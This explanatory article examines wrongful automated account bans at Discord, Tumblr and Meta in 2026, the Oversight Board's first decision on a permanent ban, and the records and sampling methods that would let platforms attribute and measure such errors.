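The team can discover that chessboards cause false matches by counting the flags that reviewers clear for each entry in the matching database. A planted picture won't reveal this problem. If one entry produces 50 flags in a day and reviewers clear all of them, the team should suspend the entry or require a closer match.

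The code that carries out bans could also have prevented the wrongful ones by rejecting any request without the reference number of a reviewer's decision confirming the violation. This check would have blocked every ban that came before a review, provided it was separate from the code containing the bug. It would also delay bans in urgent cases, such as when an account is sending threats. A service could let software suspend those accounts for a few hours and alert a person before the suspension ends.

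### Restoring accounts

Fixing the software stops new wrongful bans but doesn't lift the old ones. To lift them, a team needs a list of the affected accounts, which it can get only if it recorded the cause of each ban. Unbanning everyone the faulty software banned would be fast, but it would also readmit real offenders, 170 of the 300 in the invented example. It's safer to restore the cleared accounts immediately and move those still awaiting review to the front of the queue.

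Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected by the bug, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note, a correction written by users of X, disputed this. LevelUp also found people replying to Discord that they were still locked out. Some may have lost their accounts for other reasons. Others may have been banned because a reviewer wrongly confirmed a match, a separate error that a search for cleared accounts would miss. Discord invited anyone with a remaining problem to reply to its thread, which is a sensible fallback if someone reads the replies.

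A wrongful ban can still harm a user after the service restores their account. The ban may stay on the account's record and make the next penalty harsher, and a subscriber may have paid for weeks of service they couldn't use. If the service reported the user to the authorities, it also has to correct that report.

### Tumblr's bans in March

A smaller failure at Tumblr, a blogging network, reportedly affected fewer than 200 accounts in March 2026. Users told The Verge that the bans fell disproportionately on trans women, and many had received no specific reason. Some received an email that attributed the ban to "an internally-generated report" and said Tumblr might have used automated means to identify the content.

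Chenda Ngak, head of communications at Tumblr's parent company, Automattic, replied that many of the bans were errors and that the company had reversed them. As quoted in *Tumblr automated account bans march 2026* (2026), Ngak said an automated system had wrongly flagged several users, "including, but not limited to, members of the trans community". Automattic apologised and disabled the system while it worked on improvements.

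Disabling the system was reasonable, since it made so few bans that reviewers could take over most of its work for a while. But we can't tell from Ngak's reply whether its errors affected trans users disproportionately. Ngak confirmed that some of the people affected were trans and others were not, which would be true either way.

To answer the question, Automattic would have to compare the share of trans women among wrongly banned users with their share among users of similar active accounts. If trans women ran 5% of those accounts, about eight of 160 wrongly banned users would be expected to be trans women. Twelve could easily be chance, but 24 would be very hard to explain that way. Tumblr may not know its users' gender and has good reasons not to record it. Outside researchers could instead use what people say about themselves on public profiles, and judge each profile without knowing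 whether Tumblr had banned its owner.

The users' complaints are a good reason to do this work but can't replace it. People in a close community hear about each other's bans and compare them, so their cases are more likely to reach a journalist than the same number of bans among strangers.

### Which of Meta's systems made the mistake?

In July 2026 the New York Times reported on people whom Meta had banned from Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March over fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused the appeal and allowed no further appeal. The technology site Notebookcheck adds that Meta never told her which post was the problem.

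Meta banned Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over her accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times stepped in. Meta also restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it a second time.

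Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, while Meta, according to Notebookcheck, says people handle such decisions. Both could be true if an employee approved a decision that software had drafted. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, repeated the company's claim that its new AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff. He also said that all five bans the Times asked about came from Meta's older tools. That is plausible, because Meta announced its wider use of AI only in March, the same month it flagged Hanson's accounts, and Notebookcheck reports that one of the other bans took place the year before.

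Even so, five cases are weak evidence about the new tools. If the tools made 30% of all wrongful bans, five chosen at random would include none of theirs about 17% of the time. If they had only just come into use and made 5%, the chance would be 77%. The reply also covers only the source of each original ban. A new model could have rejected an appeal against an older model's decision, in which case both contributed to the outcome.

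The reply isn't reassuring for users in any case, because the older tools can still ban people wrongly if they are still running. Their errors are a good reason to replace them, provided Meta can show that the replacement does better on bans in particular.

#### The records that would settle it

Attributing a wrongful ban takes a record of each step. The record should include the content or its fingerprint, the model version with its score and threshold, the policy and software versions, and each reviewer's verdict. It should also show who or what decided the appeal, and any recent change to the account's password, email address or devices. With these, an investigator could tell the main causes apart:

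| Cause | What the records would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | It scored the content above its threshold; the new model, run on the same content, doesn't | Restrict or retire it |
| New model | It scored the content above its threshold; the older one doesn't | Return to the older model while retraining |
| Reviewer | A person confirmed the violation; a second person, who can't see that verdict, disagrees | Clarify the policy or retrain reviewers |
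| Action software | The final verdict didn't call for a ban | Fix the software and restore every affected account |
| Hijacker | The content breaks the rules but came from a new device after a change of password | Secure the account and return it to its owner |

Running both models on the same content is necessary because they may make the same mistakes. If both score a harmless post above their thresholds, replacing one with the other would not have prevented the ban.

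The ban of a hijacked account is easy to misclassify as correct. If hackers posted abuse material from Rodney's account, a model that flagged it was right about the content, and a reviewer would have confirmed the flag. Any measure of precision would count this as a correct removal, even though Meta punished the wrong person. Retraining the model wouldn't help and might make it miss real abuse. There can be many such cases. Constantin reports that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts.

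Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because they contain people's posts and login histories. A platform could keep the full record until the appeal deadline passes and then reduce it to version numbers, scores and verdicts. For illegal images, it could keep a fingerprint and the reference number of the matching database entry.

### The Oversight Board's first case about an account

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was its first decision about a permanent ban. In 2025 Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. The Board agreed that these threats justified the ban, but criticized how Meta had reached that decision and how it bans accounts in general.

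The case also involved a serious missed violation, because Meta did not promptly review either threat when the user posted it. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, and they had to pass on her complaints twice. Meta removed a post that insulted her after the first complaint, but identified the threats only after the second. Most people have no contacts at the company. Monitoring of the whole enforcement path should therefore also measure how long serious threats stay up between posting and first review. Measuring only from when a threat enters the queue would have missed this delay.

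Meta bans accounts in two ways. It can disable an account after a single violation that it judges, case by case, to be severe enough. Otherwise the account collects strikes, which expire after a year, and Meta disables it when the strikes reach a threshold. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision*, the Board criticises this "two-system" approach as lacking transparency and consistency.

Strikes make it harder to tell which system caused a ban. If an account is banned at ten strikes, nine from an older model and the last from a new one, wrong strikes from either model could fairly be blamed for the ban. When a strike is reversed, the software should also recount the total and lift the ban if the account is back below the threshold. Otherwise a user could win an appeal about a post and remain banned.

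The Board found too few options between these two routes. Meta suspends Facebook accounts for increasingly long periods, but it doesn't do this on Instagram. The banned account had lost access to live video ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and its owner had kept posting abuse. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension for severe violations with mitigating circumstances. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, the Board saw merit in letting a suspended user read but not post, which it expected to influence behaviour more.

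A temporary suspension would also limit the damage from mistakes. A user wrongly suspended for 30 days gets the account back even if every appeal fails. But a dangerous user returns too, so temporary suspensions suit insults better than credible death threats.

The Board set out five principles for social media companies:

- Give users clear and complete guidance on the rules for permanent bans.
- Give detailed reasons for each ban, including any part played by automation or a government request.
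- Share information with other companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Offer fair appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing, with priority for human review in borderline cases.
- Publish detailed figures on account bans.

Meta's Oversight Board also recommended a dashboard where users could see their violations, penalties and appeals, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*. This would help with monitoring too, because users could report faults more precisely. On such a page, a Discord user could have seen that an image had been cleared while the ban was still active, and reported exactly that.

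Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes board member Michael McConnell calling the bans "not only inexplicable: unexplained". Meta said it would respond in two months.

### How common are wrongful bans?

Discord's admission shows that a service can plan and carry out human review and still keep innocent people banned for weeks. Discord also explained how this happened in enough detail for other companies to test for the same fault. Tumblr's statement is less useful to them because it doesn't describe what the system looked for or why it failed.

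Counting such reports can't measure how often bans are wrong. Discord's 8,400 accounts are about one in 24,000 of its monthly users, but that figure covers only one known bug, and leaves out reviewers' mistakes and any faults Discord hasn't found. About 98% of the known cases came before the weekend that led to the disclosure. If that weekend's images had been less similar, the public might still not know about any of the cases.

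The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists two reports on the Discord case, a news article and the company's own thread. Most other articles rely on that thread, so they add little independent evidence.

There are many more complaints about Meta, but it is no easier to calculate a rate of wrongful bans from them. The Oversight Board received more than 750 valid public comments on its case. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, or after someone had hijacked their account. Some said Meta had also banned their new accounts for evading the first ban. One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* described seeing many similar stories but conceded, "I cannot independently verify each report". Some of these people may have broken the rules, and many wrongly banned people will never have heard of the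 Board.

The petition's 60,000 signatures have the same problem, since people can sign without having lost an account. They are also compatible with very different error rates. Facebook's automated systems closed 105 million accounts in six months in the EU alone. If one in a thousand of those closures was wrong, there were 105,000 wrongful closures. If one in 100,000 was wrong, there were about 1,000.

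A platform can measure its rate of wrongful bans by having experts review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, along with each account's login history. If they found 10 wrongful bans among 1,000, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Sampling each ban reason separately would keep millions of fake-account bans from hiding a high error rate among bans of real people. The reviewers should also check whether each account they clear is restored.
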